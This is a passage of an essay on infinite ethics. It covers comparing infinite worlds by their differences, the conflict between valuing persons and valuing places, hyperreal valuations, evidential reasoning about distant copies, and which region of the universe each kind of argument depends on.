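| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. If two options differ only in a finite region, everything outside it adds zero to the sum of the differences. Sandberg and Manheim's conclusion then follows without our having to ignore distant people.

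Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the rule to uncertain outcomes by comparing the probability of each value at each place. This helps because an action's effects may never stop spreading. If space lasts forever, random fluctuations in the very distant future might produce infinitely many brief conscious beings, known as Boltzmann brains, and moving a cup today might change which of them appear. But nobody can predict how a given action would change them, so their probabilities are the same for every option and cancel out when the options are compared.

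The rule gives no answer when an action predictably affects infinitely many people, some for better and some for worse. The differences might then be +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and their sum depends on the order in which one adds them. Tarsney and Wilkinson think such cases could arise if future civilisations might create new universes or carry out infinitely many computations in a finite time. Both possibilities are speculative, and Tarsney and Wilkinson consider them much less likely than infinite space. But anything that affects humanity's chances of survival also slightly affects the chance that someone will do these things. The hard cases therefore tend to be decisions about the distant future rather than everyday choices.

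A complete rule would also have to violate some principles that look obvious. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive and negative, and person n has a life of value n. If every life improves by 1, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level of value. Under a rule that depends only on how many people are at each level, the two worlds are equally good.

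Counting by people can also conflict with counting by places. In *Infinite aggregation* (2020), Wilkinson says that no theory can hold both that a world improves whenever every person gains and that it improves whenever every region of space and time gains. To illustrate with the numbered people, suppose person n starts at place n with a life of value n, then moves two places up and gains 1. Every person has gained, but place n now holds the person from two places below, whose life is worth n − 1, so every place has lost 1. Wilkinson argues that if people are what count, many worlds cannot be compared. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2022), Wilkinson finds that relativity creates a further problem for these theories but argues that they can be modified to overcome it.

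Some philosophers instead use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that adding 2 to an infinite number gives a larger one. Bostrom shows how to assign such a number to a world by recording the running total of its value. A world with values 1, 1, 1, 1… has running totals 1, 2, 3, 4…, which represent an infinite number written ω. Raising the second value to 3 gives 1, 4, 5, 6…, which is ω + 2, so a finite improvement makes the world better by exactly that amount. However, the result can depend on the order in which one counts and on an arbitrary mathematical choice needed to define the numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers to give precise infinite values to sums that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined, and applies the method to ethics.

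Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that adding up value remains a defensible approach. When our choices predictably affect only a finite number of lives, we can reason as if only those lives existed. They are less confident about choices with infinite predictable effects, and accept that there would be reason to abandon the approach if too many of these choices proved impossible to compare.

### Choices that distant copies share

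All these replies assume that an action matters only through its effects, which some philosophers dispute. Suppose an exact copy of you lives so far away that no signal or ship could ever pass between you, and you each have to decide whether to give money to a stranger. Your giving is strong evidence that your copy also gives, since the same mind is facing the same decision. Under causal decision theory, you should ignore this evidence because your choice does not cause your copy's. You should count your copy's gift too under evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.

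Under evidential decision theory, an ordinary decision could have infinite importance if space contains infinitely many copies of the person making it. Knobe and colleagues noticed that the novelist in their example might reason that deciding to write would raise the proportion of his counterparts he should expect to be writing. They set the problem aside by assuming causal decision theory. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that even a small credence in a theory of this evidential kind might make our choices bear on infinitely many people.

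Sandberg and Manheim reply that such theories do not by themselves make value infinite, because the universe might be finite and so contain only finitely many copies. They also find it "a bit perverse" to use these theories against ordinary reasoning about consequences, since people usually defend these theories on the grounds that they lead to better consequences. The first reply is sound, but the second is weak, because a rule that people adopted for its good results could still imply that more results matter than they had thought.

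Tarsney and Wilkinson's comparison rule doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose all the copies do what you do, and each gift leaves the giver worse off by 1 unit and the recipient better off by 3. Comparing person by person gives infinitely many losses of 1 and infinitely many gains of 3, which have no definite sum. Comparing regions that each contain one giver and one recipient gives a gain of 2 in every region, which makes giving infinitely better. Whether giving is better therefore depends on whether people or places are the basic units of value, and Wilkinson's result requires the same choice.

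### Which region each argument needs

Most of the arguments about "the universe" as a limit fall into three groups:

| What the argument is about | Region it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What we can do or obtain | Affectable universe, or less for slow ships and return trips | Future computation, reachable galaxies, the cost of delay, economic growth |
| What we can know, or what has influenced us | Observable universe | Curvature, repeated patterns, Lloyd's limit on past computation |
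| What exists | Whole universe | A chance origin of life, copies of the Earth, the total amount of value |

Some arguments belong to more than one group. Whether humanity will ever meet another civilisation concerns what can happen to us, but the answer depends partly on places beyond both horizons. Infinite ethics starts as a question about what exists, but becomes one about the affectable universe if we compare worlds by their differences and assume that our predictable effects are finite. Correlated choices are the main exception to the first row, because they make a decision here depend on how many similar agents exist anywhere.

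The unreachable region also matters when someone argues that an event is too improbable to have happened. An event with a chance of one in 10¹⁵⁰ at each step would almost certainly not occur in the roughly 10¹²⁰ steps that Lloyd allows the observable universe. That is a good reason not to expect it at a place chosen in advance, but it does not rule out the event somewhere in the whole universe, which may be far larger.
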